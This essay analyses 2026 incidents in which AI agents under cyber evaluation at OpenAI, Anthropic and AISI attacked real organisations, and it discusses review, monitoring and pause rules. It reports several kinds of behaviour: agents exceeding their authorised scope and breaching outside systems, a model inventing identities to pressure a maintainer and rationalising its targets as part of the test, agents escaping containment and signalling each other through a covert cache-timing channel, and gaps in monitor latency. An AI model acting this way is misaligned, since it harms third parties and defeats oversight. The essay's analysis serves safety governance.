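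OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though the version it had in July may not have done as well. Still, the reason for turning off classifiers, which is that blocking an attack changes what the test measures, doesn't apply to monitoring. Software that only watches for attacks on outsiders lets the model do everything the test requires.

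Staff had also seen warning signs well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. In their independent investigation, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, couldn't fully explain why, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

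*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could attack a network, again to help design safeguards. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

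In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, and used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

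Anthropic concluded that it should hold test environments, including those built by outside firms, to the same security standard as any other system its models use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that the original search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

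The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a skilled human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

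AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the agents had been active for up to three days. It had earlier judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring during runs. It found that some of its instructions had wrongly led the agents to think the task had no legitimate solution. This resembles OpenAI's experience with impossible tasks, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

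Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists Meta's Muse Spark model among the cases that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

The numbers from Anthropic and AISI give some idea of how common such behaviour was.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with action against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
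| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic and AISI used different models, tasks and internet access, so the gap between their shares of runs with attacks doesn't show that either was more careful. The 44 clean runs don't show that the other five models were safe, since a true attack rate of up to about 7% could still produce none. Even Anthropic's tiny share matters when a company runs so many tests, because another 100,000 runs at that rate would lead to about four more attacks.

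OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot", and the public did learn something important from it. But nobody planned to learn it that way, so the lesson can't justify running the test without monitoring. Others were slow to act on the warning. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, but AISI's agents began attacking outsiders on 25 July.

### Would a simulation or a weaker model have been enough?

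AISI later studied Mythos 5's behaviour without real targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the original test as a simulation and varied the information available to the model. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

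This weakens Anthropic's reassuring explanation of its own earlier incidents, which it described as mostly operational failures because its models had false information about where they were. That explanation fits some of the runs, but correct information might not have stopped Mythos 5.

In a similar study, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from partway through the original run. According to Kumari, the model began the attack on the software project in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If AISI had tested only one of those three, it might have seen nothing wrong.

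The simulations suggest that researchers could have found this behaviour without exposing a real maintainer to it. But the designers of the simulations already knew what to look for. A simulation can include only the people and services that its designers think of, and before July AISI hadn't expected an agent to invent identities to deceive a stranger. A model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may not be real.

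A later test shows when a weaker model can't replace a stronger one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no route deliberately left open. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models took control of the target in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so testing it alone would have made the network look secure.

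The result was useful to people outside AISI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reconsider their risks. It also cautions that the simulated company had no staff watching for attacks, one important Windows protection was off, and the simulation left out the cloud services most real companies use. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A similar mistake in isolating a test from the internet can endanger outsiders.

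### Comparing AI tests with pathogen research

AI tests are safer than work on a pandemic virus as long as the model stays on the developer's machines. A virus that escapes can spread from person to person, and nobody can switch it off. The agents in the 2026 tests ran on the testers' own computers, so the testers could end the attack by stopping the run. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to copy itself elsewhere. But if thieves steal a model, or the developer publishes it, other people can make perfect copies that the developer can't recall. Stopping a run also doesn't undo the theft of passwords and data.

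AI may be harder to contain than a virus because an agent, unlike a virus, may look for weaknesses in its containment if this seems to help with its task. Developers also have to strengthen their barriers as their models improve, while a laboratory can use much the same equipment against the same virus for years.

The two fields also differ in how many experiments they run. Only a few laboratories have made bird flu more transmissible, and each experiment takes months. Anthropic's first search alone covered more than 141,000 runs. If something goes wrong in one run in 20,000, a careful virologist might never see it, while an AI company would see it several times a year. But AI companies can learn from those small failures before a large one occurs. Virologists may not get that chance, because a single infected worker could start a pandemic.

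So far, AI tests have done much less harm than people fear from a laboratory pandemic, though more capable models could do worse. The victims lost data and had to repair their systems, but nobody is known to have died.

### Costs, benefits and the people outside

Some alignment researchers accept the comparison with gain-of-function research and argue that in both fields the decision to run an experiment depends on its risks and benefits. They point out that refusing to test is also risky, because if a model's bad behavior would be catastrophic and nobody had checked whether it might behave badly, people would be relying on luck.

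This is a good reason to test dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify every way of testing them. Suppose a cyber test would lead to safeguards that prevent 40 break-ins after a model's release. The table compares three ways to run the test, using invented numbers.

| Version of the test | Break-ins prevented later | Break-ins during the test | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet, no live monitoring | 40 | 5 | 35 |
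| Open internet, live monitoring | 40 | 0.5 | 39.5 |
| No internet | 38 | 0.1 | 37.9 |

The unmonitored test is much better than no test, which would have a net benefit of zero. But it is the worst of the three, because it causes more harm than the monitored version and the testers learn nothing extra from it. OpenAI and AISI made roughly this mistake. They had sound reasons for testing, but much weaker reasons for testing without live monitoring.

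Choosing between the other two versions is harder. The test without internet access is less realistic, so it misses a few dangers and, on a simple count, does slightly less good than the monitored one. Someone who objects to imposing risks on strangers might still prefer it, because the monitored test's 0.5 break-ins would happen to people who never agreed to take part. The test without internet access would fail to prevent two break-ins, but the testers could try to make up for those by doing more work themselves. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risks of internet access.

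These tests have already caused trouble for outsiders. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair a break-in, and a volunteer who maintains free software had to deal with an agent that was trying to deceive them. The day after AISI released its report, the programmer Simon Willison introduced it on his blog with the words "It happened again" and wrote that the institute had accidentally attacked other companies (Willison, 2026). AISI's finding of no real-world harm does not count the time and effort of the people who stopped the attacks. Those people are also a large part of why AISI found no harm, since it admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

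Testers could reduce this unfairness by compensating the people they harm, or by paying companies that volunteer their systems as targets. Compensation would also help testers weigh risks against benefits more accurately, since they would have to pay for break-ins to other people's systems. It wouldn't work for a catastrophe, because no developer could afford the compensation.

Testers may also underestimate the danger, because people who consider a kind of test too risky tend to avoid working on it. In July, two leading AI companies and a government AI security institute all learned that they had misjudged how well their tests were contained.

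## Review inside universities and AI companies

The organisations that ran the cyber tests of July 2026 judged their own precautions. Universities have long required a separate ethics committee to approve many experiments on people before they begin. The largest AI companies have review bodies too, but the reviewers work for the company, and at OpenAI the chief executive can reject their advice.

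### What an ethics committee does

Americans call a research ethics committee an institutional review board, or IRB. The main rules for these committees cover research on people that the federal government runs or funds. Under the version from the Department of Health and Human Services (2021), a committee needs at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may give the others information but can't take part in the review.

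Researchers send the committee their proposal and the volunteers' consent form, and later report on progress and any injuries. To approve a study, the committee must find that the researchers have kept the risks as low as sound research allows, will choose volunteers fairly and will ask for their informed consent. It must also find that the risks are reasonable given any benefits for the volunteers and the importance of the knowledge that the study can reasonably be expected to yield.

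The rules don't define "reasonable" with a number or formula, so two committees can disagree about the same study. But the test puts some limit on speculative claims, because a researcher who promises a cure has to persuade the committee that useful knowledge is a reasonable expectation, not just a remote hope.

The committee can approve a study, refuse it or require changes, and it must explain a refusal in writing. It checks riskier studies at least once a year and can withdraw its approval if volunteers suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the committee has approved, but they can't approve one that it hasn't. The committee must record its votes and its reasons for refusing a study, but the rules give only federal officials, not the public, access to those records.

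### The long-range-effects rule

Under federal regulations, an IRB weighing the risks of a study "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The Justice Department's version has the same clause, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

There are good reasons for this limit. A small committee can't easily foresee what society will do with a discovery. Without the limit, members could also block a study of crime or immigration because they feared its political consequences.

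But much of the danger in dual-use research comes from what people later do with the results, and the clause excludes that danger from the assessment. The committee can still count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, but it can't count the knowledge's misuse as a risk.

Suppose volunteers help test whether an AI model can teach people to grow viruses. To use invented numbers, the study might cause 0.001 expected deaths among the volunteers, lead to safeguards that save 10 lives, and give criminals a method they use to kill 50 people. An IRB that follows the rule counts the 10 lives saved and the 0.001 deaths but not the 50 killings, so it approves a study that causes about 40 more deaths than it prevents.

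Many dangerous experiments never reach an IRB because they have no human subjects. A computer generated the 2022 list of toxic molecules, and OpenAI's July test used only software agents, though it harmed Hugging Face. Hong and colleagues addressed the problem in their trial with biology novices by having a second board consider the dangers of publication. The 2026 US pathogen policy also requires reviewers to consider harm to society, but only for work with biological agents.

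### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Committees can also fail to protect the volunteers themselves. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't properly clear ammonia from the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999, doctors in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania used a modified cold virus to carry a working copy of the gene into his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

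The researchers hoped to develop a treatment for babies with the severe form of the disorder, who often die soon after birth. They had considered testing the virus on those babies, but the bioethicist Arthur Caplan advised them that parents of a dying child couldn't freely consent. They therefore recruited adults whose condition was stable. This made consent easier to defend but worsened the balance of risk and benefit, because the adults had much more to lose. The trial tested safety, and the researchers didn't expect it to cure any of the participants.

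Several warnings preceded Gelsinger's death. Monkeys had died after much higher doses of an earlier, stronger version of the virus, and Gelsinger's consent form didn't mention their deaths. A scientist on the national committee that reviewed gene therapy had thought the trial too dangerous for people who weren't seriously ill. After Gelsinger died, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have halted the trial. It also found that his ammonia level shortly before treatment was above the limit for taking part.

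James Wilson, who directed the university's gene-therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to his discoveries. The university also owned shares in Genovo. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's stake was worth about $13.5 million and the university's about $1.4 million. The consent form disclosed that Wilson and the university had a financial interest, but not its size. A university conflict-of-interest committee had reviewed the arrangement and allowed it with conditions.

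Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial, and nobody has shown that it caused Gelsinger's death. The arrangement was still bad, because the university could make money from the same risks it was supposed to protect volunteers from. The reviewers also depended on the researchers for information. The Justice Department later alleged that the team's reports to the FDA and the ethics committees had misrepresented what was happening to volunteers. In 2005 the university paid more than $500,000 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

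Gene therapy's later successes don't justify giving Gelsinger that dose after those warnings. The FDA approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, and others followed. But treating him in September, instead of first stopping to investigate the liver reactions, could at most have produced a result somewhat earlier.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich foresaw problems with a study of AI persuasion but had no power to stop it. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without telling the members, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

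The researchers tried three kinds of comment:

- A language model wrote a generic reply to the post.
- A model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another used this profile to tailor the argument.
- A model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas wrote a reply in the forum's usual style.

Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including those of a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

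In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. About 18% of the tailored comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those in the forum's style and under 3% of comments by people. If these figures are right, profiling the members, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. The comparison with people is weak because the researchers randomly assigned posts among the three AI methods but not between AI and human commenters.

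The ethics committee assessed the plan in April 2024 and considered it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but this advice wasn't binding. The researchers argued that they couldn't ask for consent without making the experiment unrealistic.

When the researchers finally told the forum's moderators about the study, the moderators complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the university promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish the study, which had deceived the forum's members and never passed peer review.

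The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question less intrusively, by testing AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving any members. That method couldn't show whether an AI would change the mind of the person who had written the post. The Zurich researchers needed to argue that this extra realism was worth deceiving people who had come to the forum for honest discussion, sometimes about painful subjects.

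### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried to fill the gap left by the long-range-effects rule with its Ethics and Society Review, which considers harm to society as well as to volunteers. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and explain how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields comments on the statement and may ask for changes. The programme doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the process.

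In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, reported on its first year, which covered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use, issues that an IRB would usually leave out. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again.

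This is evidence that the review changed plans and that researchers found it tolerable, but not that it reduced harm. There was no comparison group, and researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to speak well of a review that grants require. Serious harm is also too rare to measure in so few projects. If one project in 100 would cause it, we would expect 0.4 cases among 41 projects, so a year without any would be likely even if the review had achieved nothing.

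A better test would randomly assign several hundred proposals to either the review or the ordinary process. Independent experts who didn't know which process each proposal had gone through could then compare the final plans. They would still be judging risks rather than counting harms, but the researchers wouldn't be judging whether their own proposals had improved.

### Who reviews what at OpenAI

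AI companies' review bodies do consider large-scale misuse, such as help for someone making a biological weapon. Their weakness is a lack of independence.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's models. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or his designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group receives a report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a second report on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or his designee then makes the decision, and can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse it.

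A planned deployment usually triggers a review. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some agents for internal use only. OpenAI may also choose to examine a model partway through development if it expects severe danger. A cyber test like the one in July mainly supplies evidence for such a review, whereas a university committee would decide whether to approve the test itself. This is a serious gap when the test can harm outsiders.

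OpenAI has narrowed the gap since July by evaluating its protections during research as well as deployment. But in November 2026 it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, without specifying when they must be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

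In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, but said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document covers smaller disasters, including the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

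In the newer framework, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. This is valuable because a later reviewer can check whether those conditions still hold. But OpenAI doesn't state how likely such an incident would have to be before the risk became unacceptable, and it says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

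### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares the three companies' rules as they stood in spring 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the chief executive or his deputy | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | One or more internal councils |
| What triggers a full review | A deployment that might reach a new capability threshold | A large gain in ability, or six months of further development | A test score that reaches an "alert threshold" |
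| Who decides | Chief executive or his deputy, though the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The relevant council or councils |
| What outsiders see | Test results and reasons for major deployments, sometimes redacted | Published model reports and summaries of safety decisions | Published model reports |

Anthropic had the clearest internal check, because two people both had to approve the deployment of a dangerous model. The company also had to notify its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that owns no shares in the company but can choose some of its directors. But both approvers had a large stake in Anthropic's success. One of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was Jared Kaplan, a founder of the company. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

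Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but listed them with "and/or", so outsiders couldn't tell which would decide in a particular case. Shane Legg, a founder of the company, led its AGI Safety Council. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This was an improvement, since such models can cause harm without being released.

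None of these companies reserved a place on its main review body for a member of the public or for someone from a company that its tests might damage. A university's IRB must have at least one member from outside the institution.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

Coggins and colleagues examined whether each passage of the 2025 Preparedness Framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that it requests systematic evaluations for only a few and demands them for none. They concluded that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

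The strongest evidence for this is that the chief executive controls the process, including the reviewers' budget and staffing. OpenAI specifies that the Safety Advisory Group can't "filibuster", or hold up a decision, and asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless delay, but a group that the chief executive appoints may take it as a hint not to object.

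The word "guarantee" is a high standard, though. Coggins and colleagues object partly that the framework is only a PDF file, but that objection applies to any voluntary policy. A company may still follow a policy it could legally ignore. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its process can lead to a refusal. The framework's weakness is that outsiders can only hope OpenAI would make the same decision when holding back a model would cost it more.

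One of the paper's criticisms was also out of date. Coggins and colleagues, citing a May 2024 announcement, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped lead the board committee that oversees his safety decisions. Altman left that committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports that the committee has the final say on new model releases. If so, the committee is a stronger check than the 2025 framework provides, because the framework gives the chief executive the final decision unless the board steps in.

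The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a critic of the industry, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment makes the oversight more credible, but a board's formal power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

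### Expertise, speed and the power to refuse

Internal reviewers can study an unreleased model, read the code of the test environment and ask the engineers what worries them. They can also see commercial secrets and dangerous results that a company couldn't safely send to a large outside committee. OpenAI and other companies have begun to admit outside assessors, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes complaints that OpenAI's outside assessors have too little access to staff and internal messages.

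The speed of review also matters. A university committee normally discusses a risky study at a meeting with most of its members present. An AI company that runs more than 100,000 tests can't meet about each one, and a slow review could delay the discovery of a dangerous fault. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks.

At universities, a single member of an institutional review board (IRB) can approve a low-risk study without a meeting, but only the full committee can refuse one. Reversing this rule would make more sense for tests that might harm outsiders, so that any one reviewer could stop a test at once but only the full group could approve it. The group could also approve a class of similar tests, with monitoring and fixed limits on internet access, and meet again only if the team wanted to exceed those limits or use a much more capable model.

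Internal expertise is useful only if the experts feel free to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies the week after the company dismissed them from its safety staff. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside safety groups as they used to. This is one side's account, but Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, other reviewers may now hesitate to give unwelcome advice.

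The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, which shows how little they can see of internal review.

AI companies could keep the advantages of internal review and still adopt the university rule that officials can't approve what the reviewers have rejected. Suppose the chief executive and the reviewers would each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous experiments. If the reviewers only give advice, the chief executive can still let through 20%. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get through. But requiring both to approve would also block more safe experiments. If each would wrongly refuse 10% of them, together they would refuse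 19%.

The reviewers' mistakes won't be independent if the reviewers owe their jobs to the chief executive. If they followed his view half the time, 12% of dangerous experiments would get through instead of 4%. A veto would therefore work better if the board's safety committee appointed the reviewers and had to approve any decision to dismiss them.

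## Pausing, restarting and outside rules for AI experiments

A careful review can approve an experiment that later goes wrong, so someone needs the power to stop it. The FDA said researchers continued Jesse Gelsinger's trial after earlier volunteers had suffered reactions that should have halted it. Many clinical trials guard against this by having independent monitors check the results against a stopping rule during the trial.

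### How a clinical trial stops early

Large trials of treatments for serious illness often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee knows who is getting the new drug, which the patients and their doctors usually don't, and it looks at the results at planned points during the trial. It can recommend stopping the trial because the drug is harming people, because the drug clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show anything.

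The trial's designers set the limits in advance because checking the results repeatedly makes a lucky result more likely. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test. If researchers apply that test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 14%. One common remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence early on. At the first of five checks, researchers may stop the trial only if a useless drug would produce such strong results at most about five times in a million. At the last check, that limit is about 4%. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for success.

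In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they expected to save lives. No doctor could have seen from a handful of their own patients that two of these drugs were increasing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped testing those two early, in 1989, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

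A monitoring committee normally only advises the trial's sponsor, which decides whether to follow the advice. But a sponsor that ignores a warning may have to answer to a regulator with the power to stop the trial. If the FDA puts an American drug trial on hold, the sponsor can't resume until the agency agrees.

Developers also need to set limits in advance for restarting an AI experiment. Suppose each round of simulated attacks has a 10% chance of missing a leak in a test environment. If the developer repeats the test up to ten times and accepts the first clean round, the leaky environment has a 65% chance of passing. Repairs between rounds would lower this risk, but the developer should still decide beforehand how many clean rounds to require.

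### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The table shows what outsiders knew about the conditions for restarting.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Restart condition published beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | None known; OpenAI described the measure in August |
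| 7 August | Internal work with its Astra model that fell short of new security controls | Meeting the controls |
| Announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | None known |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | "More evidence of alignment" |
| 20 September to 1 October | Frontier RL training and internal use of frontier models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
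| Reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting its safety standards |

OpenAI's August posts attribute these decisions to the company and don't name the people who made them, though its Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to its leadership.

The decision of 7 August came closest to following a clinical stopping rule. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

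After several days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level of ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. It didn't wait for proof, which is sensible when an error could harm outsiders. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and started a limited release two days later.

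The rule still left a lot to OpenAI's judgement. The company ran the tests, interpreted words such as "many", and decided when its safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. The rule also came too late for the Hugging Face attack, which didn't involve Astra. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier AI training in August, citing the July attack and the early evidence about Astra. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman also said the models' abilities were improving much faster, and that the company had committed to step in if they advanced faster than its safety work. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026).

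OpenAI wanted to use the smaller runs to check its safeguards and learn how the models behaved before starting the largest one. This is a good way to reduce risk if the smaller runs behave like the large one. But "more evidence of alignment" could mean one more favourable test or 100. When the large run started on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI described it as on hold, outsiders had no published limit to compare the evidence with.

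OpenAI gave no total for the money or time it lost to the slowdown. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still waiting for more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work to them first, which reduced how much the pause delayed research that might make later experiments safer.

Reports disagree about the date of the incident that led to OpenAI's September training pause. NDTV, using a syndicated report, gives 2 September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which gives 20 September. The Tribune quotes the company as saying training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to the 20th. The earlier date is probably a typo that dropped a zero.

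OpenAI says it paused because a research model had found a way out of its "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, links the pause to the discovery that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. Both discoveries may have influenced the company, but only the first explains why it concentrated on containment.

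OpenAI then had teams of its most capable hacking agents look for weaknesses in its research systems. After July it had kept connections to a few outside services for purposes such as logging and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services. They also escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Some agents that were supposed to be kept separate found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

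OpenAI says it fixed weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. The red-teaming was much better evidence than a general feeling that the system was safe, because the agents were trying to prove it unsafe. But in the statement The Tribune quotes, the company claims only that its agents found no easy way to get online without the monitors noticing. Escape might still be possible by a difficult route, or by an easy one that the monitors would notice.

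The monitors' speed therefore matters. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. That might give an agent nearly an hour to act, which could be enough to steal a password or copy a database. A stronger model might also find a route that the testers' agents had missed, so each new model would need new tests.

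The public learned on 23 October that training had restarted 22 days earlier. Before the restart, OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press, but outsiders had no published test they could use to check that confidence. OpenAI now intends to keep frontier training off the live internet until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't explained what those improvements would be.

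Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision protected customers, and OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from an October release. But the decision was about release and didn't by itself prevent OpenAI from experimenting further with the model internally.

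In November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The argument is reasonable, since a developer that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Restart conditions should also be public, because a developer becomes more tempted to accept weaker evidence as this disadvantage grows.

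OpenAI may be tempted to loosen its limits as it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, the company's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing document, which dated mostly from 2023. New dangers may require new rules, but a trial that changed its limits after seeing the results would lose much of its protection. The same is true of the framework unless the old limits stay in force until stricter ones replace them.

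### Anthropic's shorter list of pauses

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, after OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had also paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it investigated its own systems and decided when to resume.

Anthropic later delayed the first phase of training new models by at least six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company made this decision independently of any security incident.

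A fixed-length pause is easy for outsiders to understand, but it can end before the safety work does. If Anthropic's researchers needed ten weeks to fix a fault, the risk would still be there when a six-week pause ended. OpenAI's September pause was tied more closely to repairs, but outsiders couldn't tell in advance which repairs would be enough. A better rule would combine a minimum delay with a published test that the developer must pass before restarting.

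### Requiring a safety case before training continues

On 28 September, during its second training pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Such a rule could have covered the training run behind the September incident. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than an aircraft's or a nuclear plant's.

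According to the Chinese news site DoNews, the guidelines call for several senior people to review the documents, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for training would also be responsible for the safety case and incident response, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would stop automatically.

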